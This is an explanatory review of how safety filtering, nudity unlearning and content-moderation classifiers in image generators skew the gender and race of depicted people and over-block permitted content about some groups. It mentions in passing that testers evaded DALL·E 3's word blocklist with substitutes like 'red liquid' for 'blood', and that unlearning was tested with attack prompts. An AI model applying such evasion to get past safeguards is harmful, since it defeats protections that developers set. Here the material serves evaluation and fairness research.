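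The method needs a fairly weak classifier. OpenAI worried that a powerful one would learn the filter's own rule and give every image that had passed the filter the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could detect broad categories, such as dogs, but couldn't predict whether a particular dog image would pass. It used a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on top of a small CLIP model.

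After fine-tuning with the new weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had seen bias. The changes in the frequencies of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% each, in opposite directions. (OpenAI's post attaches the earlier figures to the wrong words at this point, so it isn't clear which of the two ended up slightly too common.)

A caption count is only a proxy for who the model will depict. The filters work on images, and a photograph of a woman may have a caption without the word "woman", such as "our new CEO" or "summer sale". The count also combines women in offices with women on beaches, so the total for "woman" could recover while images of female executives stay rare. And it describes the training data, which the model may not reproduce faithfully.

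Reweighting is meant to restore the ratio in the unfiltered data, so even when it works, the model still draws mostly male CEOs. It also can't restore a kind of picture if no examples survived the filter. And giving a picture a weight of 4 is like showing it to the model four times, which could work against a provenance goal. In the same post, OpenAI reports that its models sometimes reproduced training images verbatim, and that these images had many near-duplicates in the data. It cut almost a quarter of the dataset to remove such duplicates. OpenAI doesn't report whether reweighting brought any of the copying back.

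### DALL·E 3 and looser filters

A year later, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave OpenAI more training data and, it reports, reduced the model's bias against generating women, who were over-represented among the sexual images the filters caught.

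The card gives no before-and-after figures for this. It reports that people in DALL·E 3's images tended by default to look white, female and young, so the images did not lack women overall. But that finding came partly from a trial in which users chose their own prompts, and it doesn't show what the model drew for "a ceo".

Looser filters probably also increased the need for later safeguards. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sometimes made suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts. OpenAI added a classifier for finished images and a way of steering generation away from what the classifier detected. At launch, 0.7% of the prompts in a set designed to provoke unintended suggestive images still produced them.

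### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI went through a similar reversal in about two weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes training on a subset of LAION-5B, a much larger successor to LAION-400M, after removing adult content with LAION's own filter. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users it had to stop people from generating either images of children or pornography, because a model that could produce both was likely to lead to disaster.

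The filter gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to the model card that Microsoft hosts, Stability AI set the limit at 0.1, which the card calls conservative. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this limit excludes even an image with an 85% chance of being harmless.

Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the adult-content filter used for version 2.0 had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". That version was better at buildings, interiors and wildlife, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company fine-tuned the model on data from a less aggressive filter, with a limit of 0.98 for the last 155,000 training steps. It reported better anatomy and hands, and said the new setting still removed adult content with fewer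 false positives.

Stability AI didn't say whether the strict filter removed more women than men, so this case is evidence only that a nudity filter can remove images of people in general. Comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the 1.x models wouldn't settle the question, because 2.0 also had a new text encoder. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 would be better, although 2.1 also had extra training.

### Quality filters also select people

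Filtering data for quality rather than safety can also change who appears in it. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited a common filter that uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and keeps the top 30%. They ran it on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's CommonPool, an academic collection of web images, and compared how often it kept data about different groups. They identified groups from words in the captions and, for about 11,000 images containing a single face, from software that guesses age, gender or race.

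| Pictures | Female excluded | Male excluded |
|---|---|---|
| All single faces | 75% | 72% |
| Faces aged 0–9 | 72% | 77% |
| Faces aged 10–19 | 76% | 77% |
| Faces aged 40–49 | 80% | 72% |
| Faces aged 50–59 | 76% | 72% |
| Faces aged 60–69 | 78% | 72% |
| Faces labelled Black | 71% | 65% |
| Captions with "Asian" | 40% | 52% |
| Captions with "Latino" or similar | 59% | 64% |
| Captions with "European" | 32% | 27% |

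The filter favoured girls over boys and middle-aged men over middle-aged women. There were 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the group that was already smaller lost a larger share of its pictures. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" were among the least likely to pass the filter, as was text in non-Western languages.

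CLIP's associations may explain some of this. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP labelled men as "executive" or "doctor" more often than it did women. A correctly captioned photograph of a female executive might therefore get a lower score and be filtered out, which would skew the prompts that worried OpenAI. Consistent with this, captions containing "career" or "technology" passed the filter more often when they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women.

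But these are correlations. Some groups' pictures may come from websites that write worse captions, and the filter would then remove more of them even if CLIP had no bias. The software's guesses about age, gender and race are also unreliable, and some of the caption combinations are rare. Hong and colleagues didn't train an image generator on the filtered data or audit CommonPool's sexual-content filter, which runs earlier, though they estimate it missed at least 6.3 million sexually explicit captions.

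Another quality filter shifts the gender balance the other way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is. Developers used it to choose training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The study compared the top-scoring images with a pool of about 1.2 billion that had met a lower standard. Captions mentioning women were more common among the top images than chance would predict, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Among roughly 625,000 top images, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 20 contained "lesbian" and 9 contained "transgender".

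A developer who uses both a nudity filter and an aesthetic filter could therefore end up with a normal number of women overall, but the two filters may select different kinds of pictures. The dataset might gain glamorous portraits and still lack women at work, even though a count of "woman" in the captions would look normal.

### Controlled training runs

The best evidence comes from training the same model on different data, because dataset audits can't show what a model will generate. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other option Mostaque described, removing children instead of adult content. They trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design on two datasets, with and without automatic filtering of children, and asked people to rate the pictures.

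The filtering changed how the models depicted adults. Raters judged the women in pictures of "mother" to be older when the model was trained on filtered data. On LAION-Face, one of the datasets, models trained on filtered data also drew "woman" and "mother" more often as paintings or other stylized images. Creţu and colleagues also noticed more mothers wearing head coverings but didn't measure this. A standard image-quality score hardly reflected any of these changes.

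Creţu and colleagues then tried a filter with fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, this fixed the age shift for "mother" and the stylized pictures of "woman". On the other dataset, it created new problems, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylized mothers. Removing pictures of children inevitably removes many pictures of mothers too, so a more accurate filter can't avoid every side effect. They expect larger datasets to help a model draw such subjects, but not to correct the skew in how it draws them.

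In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent experiment on filtering unsafe images. They trained a modern 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million images, varying only the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. The models produced the following results on a set of mostly adversarial prompts.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
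|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helps, but most of the problem remains. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all considered safe, they lost another 14.7% of the data, and the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. They suspect the model can assemble unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on attractive, entirely safe images raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%.

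On harmless prompts, about 1% of the images from every model were unsafe, regardless of the training data. The CEO problem, however, appeared on an ordinary prompt. If both results hold in general, filtering mainly protects against people who are trying to get unsafe images, while the fairness problem affects everyone who asks for a picture of a CEO. That may overstate the contrast, since an early version of DALL·E 3 made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts. Friedrich and colleagues also used mostly synthetic training images from other generators, whose developers may already have filtered their own data.

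The results also give some support to narrow filters like those OpenAI adopted for DALL·E 3. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that those images added to the unsafe rate. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer could therefore leave many pictures of weapons in the data without making the model much less safe. Filters for nudity and sexual content do the most good, but they are also the most likely to remove women.

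Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but their scores (FID, CLIP score and ImageReward, which predicts which pictures people prefer) don't measure who the pictures depict. They have released their trained models, so other researchers could repeat OpenAI's GLIDE comparison on a 2026 model by prompting the 0% and 1.2% versions for CEOs, nurses and mothers and counting who appears.

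## Unlearning nudity can make a model depict mostly men

A developer who can't afford to retrain a model on filtered data can instead use unlearning to remove nudity from the finished model. Unlearning takes far fewer images, often a few hundred generated for the purpose, but their gender mix can still change who the model depicts.

Wei and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods and measured the gender balance of the resulting images. They generated 1,000 images from prompts that don't mention gender and 1,530 from prompts covering 153 occupations. They used the I2P prompts to measure the remaining nudity.

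Two of the methods, UCE and SPM, need only text. UCE is the weight edit from Gandikota and colleagues, and SPM attaches small extra layers to the network. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that SPM calculates how close each prompt is in meaning to the unwanted concept and has little effect on distant prompts.

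EraseDiff, ScissorHands and SalUn fine-tune the model on a forget set of nude pictures and a retain set of acceptable ones. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced EraseDiff, which trains the model to denoise the forget set incorrectly while continuing to train it on the retain set. ScissorHands resets the weights that matter most for the forget set, then retrains the model.

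### The methods that kept the balance left the most nudity

The bias score is the distance between the model's gender shares and an even split:

$$\text{bias} = \sqrt{(p_w - 0.5)^2 + (p_m - 0.5)^2}$$

where $p_w$ is the share of images that show women and $p_m$ the share that show men. The two shares add up to 1, so the score equals $\sqrt{2}\,\lvert p_w - 0.5\rvert$. It is 0 for an even split and 0.707 when everyone has the same gender. Working backwards from the scores on neutral prompts gives the approximate splits in the third column.

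| Model | Bias | Implied gender split | Nudity rate on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 57–43 | 16.73% |
| SPM | 0.00 | 50–50 | 9.67% |
| UCE | 0.09 | 56–44 | 8.76% |
| EraseDiff | 0.36 | 75–25 | 3.13% |
| ScissorHands | 0.62 | 94–6 | 1.59% |
| SalUn | 0.72 | beyond 100–0 | 2.17% |

SPM and UCE added no bias, but each left more than half of the original nudity. The other three methods left less than a fifth of it and made the gender balance much worse. SalUn's score is 0.62 higher than the original 0.10, and the "6x" in the abstract is the size of that increase relative to the original score.

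Chen and colleagues found the same ranking for safety in their tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4. On prompts that an attack tool had written to get around safeguards, SalUn removed 74% of the nudity, UCE 49% and SPM only 1%. SPM probably scored low on both tests for the same reason that it has a good gender balance, which is that it has little effect on prompts far from "nudity". Those prompts include "a person", but also many that produce nudity without naming it.

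### How a score can exceed its maximum

SalUn's 0.72 is higher than the formula allows, because Wei and colleagues corrected the gender counts for mistakes by the classifier that labels the images. The correction, CLEAM, comes from *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023).

Suppose a classifier recognises women with accuracy $a_w$ and men with accuracy $a_m$. The share of images it labels as women, $\hat{p}_w$, then includes the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong:

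$$\hat{p}_w = p_w\,a_w + (1-p_w)(1-a_m)$$

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

$$p_w = \frac{\hat{p}_w - (1-a_m)}{a_w - (1-a_m)}$$

Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy as 0.998 for women and 0.975 for men, which means it labels 2.5% of men as women. If CLIP labels 10% of a model's images as women, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.025) / 0.973, or 7.7%. The errors matter most when a model depicts mostly men, because even a small error rate can then mislabel more men as women than there are women in the images.

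The correction seems to work well. Teo and colleagues labelled about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures by hand and compared their labels with CLIP's. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the hand labels gave 18.6% women, CLIP gave 20.3%, and the corrected figure was 18.7%. Over four prompts, the average relative error fell from 5.75% to 0.44%.

But the formula can also return a negative share of women. With those accuracies, CLIP should mislabel 25 out of 1,000 men as women. If it mislabels only 16, the formula subtracts more women than CLIP counted, and the corrected share is about −0.9%, which gives a bias of 0.72. (If CLIP counted no women, the bias would be 0.74.) This can happen by chance, or because the accuracies were measured on photographs of celebrities and generated men may be easier to classify. Assuming Wei and colleagues used similar accuracies, SalUn's score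 means that almost everyone the model drew was a man.

### What SalUn learns from its two sets

SalUn begins by choosing which weights to change. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *SalUn*, measure how strongly the model's loss on the forget pictures depends on each weight. They then freeze the half of the weights that matter least and train the other half to minimise

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\rVert^2 + \beta\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

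Here $x_t$ is a picture from the forget set with noise added, $c$ is the unwanted concept and $c'$ is a harmless one, such as a clothed person. The first term trains the model to respond to a request for nudity as it would to the harmless request. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, weighted by $\beta$.

This objective doesn't refer to gender, but Wei and colleagues found that 98% of the people in SalUn's forget set were women and 69% of those in its retain set were men. The images were synthetic, so the imbalance presumably reflects what a generator produces when prompted for nude and clothed people.

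Suppose the forget set and the retain set each have 100 pictures, with one person in each picture. The forget set has 98 women and 2 men, and the retain set has 31 women and 69 men. Of the 129 women, 76% are in the forget set, compared with 3% of the 71 men. Someone who assigned every woman to the forget set and every man to the retain set would be right 167 times out of 200, so gender is almost as good a guide as nudity to what the model should forget.

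SalUn's choice of weights probably makes this worse. It selects weights that matter for the forget pictures, and nearly all of those pictures show women, so the selection is likely to include weights the model uses to draw women in general. The retain set then trains the model further on drawing men.

Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the proportions of women and men in the sets, and they attribute the increased bias to the skewed synthetic data. The retain set alone seems too weak to explain the result, because a model that copied its gender mix would draw 69% men, for a bias of 0.27, well below 0.72. The algorithm also matters, since EraseDiff learns from both kinds of set too but ended at about 75–25.

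Chen and colleagues found independent evidence that SalUn forgets more than nudity. They compared how much each of 13 methods reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced exposed feet, armpits and bellies. A well-aimed method should reduce the first group more. SalUn had the worst result, reducing the second group by 6.4 percentage points more than the first. Chen and colleagues think that learning from unsafe pictures led the model to associate the whole body with nudity. That can't be the whole explanation, because MACE, which also learns from unsafe pictures, reduced the first group by 3.5 points more than the second.

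Making an image classifier forget one group can also affect other groups of the same gender. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) made CLIP classifiers forget the category "young female" and measured the effect on other groups. The effects followed gender rather than age in all three sizes of CLIP. In CLIP's embeddings, young women were more similar to older women (0.945, where 1 means identical direction) than to young men (0.885). Unlearning nudity with a forget set that mostly shows women could similarly affect a model's depictions of other women, although this experiment didn't involve image generation.

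### Rebalancing the sets

This bias is easier to correct than the bias from filtering web data because the training images are synthetic. OpenAI had to reweight the images left after filtering, whereas a developer using SalUn can generate more nude men and more clothed women. The sets are also small; Chen and colleagues used 600 generated images for methods of this kind.

Making both sets half women and half men may not give the best result, because the original model is already slightly imbalanced, the two sets influence it differently, and changing the mix can also affect how much nudity the model unlearns. Wei and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation to search for the best gender mix.

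The search has two settings, the share of women in the forget set and the share in the retain set. Testing one combination means running the unlearning method, generating images and measuring both bias and nudity. Testing every combination in steps of ten percentage points would take 121 runs. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer runs because it fits a statistical model to the results so far. This statistical model estimates how good each untested combination would be and how uncertain that estimate is. The search next tries a combination that is predicted to do well or could greatly improve the estimates.

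The fairer versions produced somewhat more nudity. On the I2P prompts, the share of nude images rose from 2.17% to 2.95% for SalUn and from 1.59% to 4.68% for ScissorHands. Both rates are still far below the original model's 16.73% and well below those of SPM and UCE.

SalUn removed 87% of the original nudity before the repair and 82% after it. ScissorHands' removal rate fell further, from 90% to 72%, and a developer might reasonably hesitate over that drop.

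There are at least two possible reasons why adding men to the forget set makes nudity removal less effective. Some of the original drop in nudity may have come from the model drawing fewer women, as with UCE's joint edit, in which case bringing women back would bring back some of the nudity. Adding men also leaves fewer examples of the nude women the model most often draws, so it may learn to avoid them less reliably. The overall nudity rates don't show which reason matters more.

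Whoever sets the search's objective also has to choose how much nudity to accept for a given improvement in balance. A developer whose users include children might choose differently from one making a tool for figure drawing.

### How far to trust the measurements

The original model's bias depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Teo and colleagues used four prompts that began with "A photo with the face of" and ended with a neutral phrase. "A person" produced 55% women, "a human being" 26%, "one person" 23% and "an individual" 19%. On Wei and colleagues' scale, these biases run from 0.07 to 0.44, so an unedited model can look more biased with one neutral phrase than EraseDiff did in their test. The "six times" figure is therefore a poor guide to results with other prompts, though prompt wording doesn't explain why SalUn produced almost no women.

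The occupation prompts cover more situations, but 1,530 images are only ten per occupation. With ten images, a perfectly balanced model would produce a split of 7–3 or worse about a third of the time, so the set can show a general shift towards men but can't reliably show a change within a single occupation, such as plumbers. An overall average can also hide stereotypes, because mostly female nurses and mostly male engineers could add up to an even split.

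A classifier with only two labels also leaves out non-binary people and has to guess gender from appearance. It may assign a gender when nobody is in the picture, which matters because some methods of removing nudity remove people altogether. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, prompted edited models for a person and checked whether CLIP matched the result to "person" better than to 80 unrelated objects. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 passed 97% of the time and SPM 96%. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts, passed 36% of the time, and STEREO, another method built to resist attacks, 11%. AdvUnlearn removed 92% of the nudity in Chen and colleagues' attack test, but part of that reduction may come from generating fewer people.

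People who inspected the images largely agreed with these scores (a correlation of 0.905). But the choice of scoring network matters a lot. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar network called SigLIP, AdvUnlearn's score rose to 80%, higher than the original model's 47%. Their table doesn't support their claim that the ranking of methods is consistent between the two networks.

Their fix, ReCARE, protects harmless concepts that often appear alongside nudity. It collects the words that CLIP associates with a set of nude pictures and groups them by their distance from "nudity". It discards the closest group, which includes words such as "naked", and the most distant group, which it treats as irrelevant. It then removes any other words that are too similar to "nudity", and the unlearning process tries to preserve the rest. With ReCARE, the model produced no nudity on the ordinary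 test prompts and still drew a recognisable person 94% of the time.

This might not restore the gender balance, though. Kim and colleagues list "scarlett", which they describe as a common female name, as an example of an irrelevant association. This suggests that CLIP linked the nude pictures with women, which is the association a fairness repair would need to address. A model could also get a perfect score on their test by drawing only men. The most useful evaluation would count how many pictures contain people and record who those people are.

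The nudity rates also need careful reading, because Wei and colleagues used a broad definition of exposed content. Such definitions are common. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) still counts exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests as nudity, along with genitals and female breasts. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025), a detector found 1,234 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including 330 armpits and 391 female breasts. A woman in a sleeveless top could therefore count as a moderation failure. Under a narrower definition, restoring women to SalUn's pictures might increase nudity less, or the increase might consist mostly of sexual images that a developer does want to avoid.

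### Race and newer models

The closest later work to a replication is *EMMA*, a benchmark by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) that covers race as well as gender. (Its first author is a different Wei.) It compares images rather than counting the people in them. For gender, it measures how similar images from a neutral prompt are to images from a male prompt, then subtracts the neutral images' similarity to images from a female prompt. A positive score means the neutral images look more like the male ones. For race, it compares neutral images with those from prompts for White, Black and Asian people.

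These are the scores after removing seven kinds of unsafe content, including sexual, hateful and self-harm images. CA, ESD, UCE and MACE started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and FMN from 2.1.

| Model | Male over female | White over Black | White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CA | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| UCE | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
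| MACE | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

All four methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 moved the neutral images towards the male ones, but UCE moved them only slightly, which fits its small effect in the 2024 experiment. The results for race are mixed. UCE increased the preference for White over Asian people by two-thirds, while ESD reduced the preference for White over Black people. *EMMA* describes ESD as consistently amplifying both gender and ethnic bias, but the table contradicts this for race.

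It is hard to tell how much any of these changes would matter to a user, because a similarity difference of 0.006 can't be converted into a number of missing women and the table gives no margins of error. The score can also improve because the model is damaged. If the model draws everyone alike, pictures from the male and female prompts will be about equally similar to the neutral ones, and the bias will seem to disappear. This may have happened with FMN, which reduced all three scores but also lowered recognition of ordinary objects in its images from 95% to 77%.

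Wei, Nakashima and Garcia didn't test SalUn, EraseDiff or ScissorHands, so the most dramatic results from 2024 still come from one experiment with one old model. Extending the repair to race would also be harder than applying it to gender alone. Two genders and five racial groups make ten combinations, so each set would have nine proportions to choose, and the search would cover 18 settings instead of two.

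Researchers have also applied nudity removal to newer models, but the usual scores wouldn't reveal whether those models now depict mostly men. *UnHype* (2026) tests it on FLUX using I2P, FID and CLIP score. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) shows sample pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. It steers generation instead of retraining the model, so it has no forget set that could be skewed. However, the direction it steers away from could still contain features the model associates with women.

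*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) works with models such as SD-Turbo, which generate a picture in very few steps. For nudity, it plots the reduction in exposed body parts against LPIPS, a measure of how much a picture has changed. If unlearning replaced a woman with a man, the plot would show this only as a change in the picture, as it would a different background.

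## Prompt and image filters that block some groups more than others

Prompt filters control which requests reach a finished model, and image filters control which of its pictures the user sees. Unlike data filtering and unlearning, these filters don't change what the model can draw, but they can block permitted content about one group more often than similar content about another.

### How a filter reaches a decision

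The simplest filter is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. OpenAI used blocklists for DALL·E 3, but testers could get around word-based filters by asking for "red liquid" instead of "blood". A blocklist also rejects harmless uses of a listed word along with harmful ones.

A text classifier scores each prompt, usually from 0 to 1, for each kind of forbidden content, and the system blocks the prompt if any score passes a threshold. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so it picks up any word that is common in the forbidden ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on data like this can reduce its errors by treating "gay" as a warning sign, but it will then also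 give "a gay couple cooking dinner" a higher score.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Some early ones measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured, so they misjudged people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*). Neural networks learn subtler cues from labelled pictures, but if most of the sexual pictures in their training data show women, a bra or a breast can raise a harmless picture's score for sexual content.

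### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose a company allows pictures of people in swimwear but forbids sexual ones. It tests its image filter on 100 permitted and 20 forbidden pictures of each gender, with these invented results:

| Score | Permitted, women | Permitted, men | Forbidden, women | Forbidden, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 70 | 88 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
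| 0.7 to 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Above 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the filter blocks 15 of the permitted pictures of women and 4 of the permitted pictures of men, so its false-positive rate (or over-blocking rate) is 15% for women and 4% for men. It also misses 6 of the 20 forbidden pictures of men but only 1 of the 20 forbidden pictures of women, because it gives pictures of men lower scores throughout.

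Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false-positive rates to 5% for pictures of women and 1% for pictures of men. The gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 4, but permitted pictures of women are now five times as likely to be blocked, up from just under four times. The change therefore makes the filter fairer if fairness is measured by the difference between the rates, but less fair if it is measured by their ratio.

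### Identity words in text filters

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether a word itself raises a filter's score by swapping it for another and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. They used 34 pairs of minority and majority terms and tested commercial filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, on about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and about 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain.

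On average, "gay" scored 0.24 higher than its majority counterpart, while the broader LGBTQ+ label scored only 0.05 higher. If a harmless sentence about a straight couple scored 0.35, an increase of 0.24 would give the same sentence about a gay couple a score of 0.59, above a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latin American people mostly lowered the score.

Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people in one dataset, although only 200 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also had very high false-positive rates for text about Muslims, but swapping in words for Muslims had little effect on its scores, so identity words don't explain every such error. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the filter may have reacted to related words such as "Islam".

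Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran about 568,000 texts through five filters, including online comments and the plots of films and television episodes. They divided each group's false-positive rate by the overall rate, so a result of 2 means that the filter wrongly flags permitted text about the group twice as often as permitted text in general. (For filters that return only scores, they compared median scores instead.)

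The filters performed worst overall on text about non-Christian religions. All five were more likely to flag it wrongly or score it too high, even after the researchers accounted for text length and dataset type. On the comments and other short texts, OpenAI's filter had a ratio of 2.19 for this group. On the plots and other longer texts, its worst ratio was 5.05, for text about men. The plots probably contributed more to this than the word "man" did, since many of the wrongly flagged texts described shootings and other action scenes.

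The reasons for flagging also differed by group. Filters more often marked text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation (including heterosexuality) as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. A link between disability and self-harm might explain the refusal of "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" that Smith and colleagues described.

These results matter for image generators because OpenAI used its text-moderation system to check messages in ChatGPT when it launched DALL·E 3. But neither team tested image prompts, which are usually shorter than a film plot and less hostile than an online argument. The results also depend on the filter. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, seven moderation systems classified hateful statements about Christians very differently, but agreed more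 on those about race, gender or sexual orientation.

### Refused prompts and black squares

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) put terms for different gender identities into ten prompt templates, such as "Portrait of a smiling [person] stroking [their] dog lying on couch", and generated four images per prompt with each of three image generators.

DALL·E 2 refused some versions of the dog prompt that contained "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted it with only "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the filter reacted to the combination of "stroking" and a gender-identity term. However, some prompts with that combination were accepted, so the combination alone can't have been enough to trigger a refusal.

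Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs a safety filter on each finished picture and replaces it with a black square if the filter classifies it as unsafe. "Transgender" prompts produced black squares most often, but "A woman" also produced them. The same prompt could produce three pictures and one black square, so the prompt text can't have been the cause.

The filter may have been right to replace some of those images with black squares. Across the three models, annotators saw nudity or implied nudity in 12% of the images for trans identities and 14% of those for two-spirit people, an Indigenous North American identity. Both rates were significantly higher than for terms such as "woman" that don't mention trans status. If the model sexualises trans people and the filter then removes the results, a looser filter would only show users more unwanted nudity, so the model itself has to be fixed. Ungless and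 colleagues couldn't see the blocked images, so their study gives no false-positive rate.

### Women's bodies in image filters

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that three "not safe for work" classifiers had the bias against women mentioned earlier, even for pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on pictures of younger people and people with lighter skin, so they don't always disadvantage the same groups as other systems.

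In the best-known tests, published in The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for "raciness", or sexual suggestiveness, and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a medical photograph of a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence.

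Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, then tested the tool on himself. Bare-chested, he scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and it was 99% when he held the bra beside him. So the tool may have reacted more to the garment than to a woman's body. The effect on women is much the same either way, because they are the ones who usually wear bras.

The Guardian reported these examples without publishing an error rate for each gender. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial investigation did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women.

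Riccio and colleagues measured the error rates of three classifiers on 3,173 artworks tagged as male or female nudes. They treated every artwork as safe, so any flag counted as a mistake.

| Classifier | False positives, women | False positives, men |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% |

Two of the three classifiers blocked art showing women at a higher rate than art showing men. OpenNSFW2 treated the genders about equally, but it blocked more than a third of the art. Private Detector made few mistakes on art partly because it flagged less overall. It caught only 72% of a set of pornographic pictures, while the others each caught about 95%. All three classifiers flagged the same 81 artworks, 75 of which showed a woman. This imbalance is partly due to the collection, which had about four times as many female nudes as male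 ones.

A classifier's scores alone can't show whether women are really more sexualised than men in generated pictures, and the same is true of training data. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran an unsafe-image detector on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 after noticing how often the women showed bare skin, and it warns that such detectors may themselves be biased against women. The same caution applies to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which sampled pictures from CivitAI, because the site assigns its ratings partly with automatic classifiers. In that sample, 85% of the pictures of women had a rating other than the safest one, compared with 74% of those of men. To tell a biased model from a biased filter, people have to decide which pictures are permitted before the filter scores them.

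### DALL·E 3's racy-image classifier

OpenAI added a classifier to check the pictures DALL·E 3 produces. A CLIP network turns each picture into a list of features, and a small model turns those features into a score. OpenAI first labelled a training picture unsafe if its text filter rejected the prompt used to make the picture. Many of these labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can still produce a safe picture.

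OpenAI then cleaned the labels using an image-rating service from Microsoft. OpenAI ranked the pictures by Microsoft's score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose a score threshold for relabeling. Cleaning reduced the false-positive rate on one test set from 16.9% to 9.6%, with almost no loss in detection. After further changes, the final classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable pictures.

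The cleaning may also have passed on Microsoft's errors. If the service scored harmless pictures of women too high, some of them would have entered the training data labelled as racy, and OpenAI's classifier would have learned to repeat the mistake. The manual check wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because it set a single cut-off, which can correct scores that are too high for all pictures but not scores that are too high only for women.

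This is an inference without direct evidence. The Guardian's tests began in 2021, two years before DALL·E 3, and may have involved a different version of Microsoft's service. Cleaning could even have reduced bias by removing bad labels that the text filter produced in reaction to identity words. The drop in false positives doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's results aren't split by gender and the rate could have fallen much more for men than for women.

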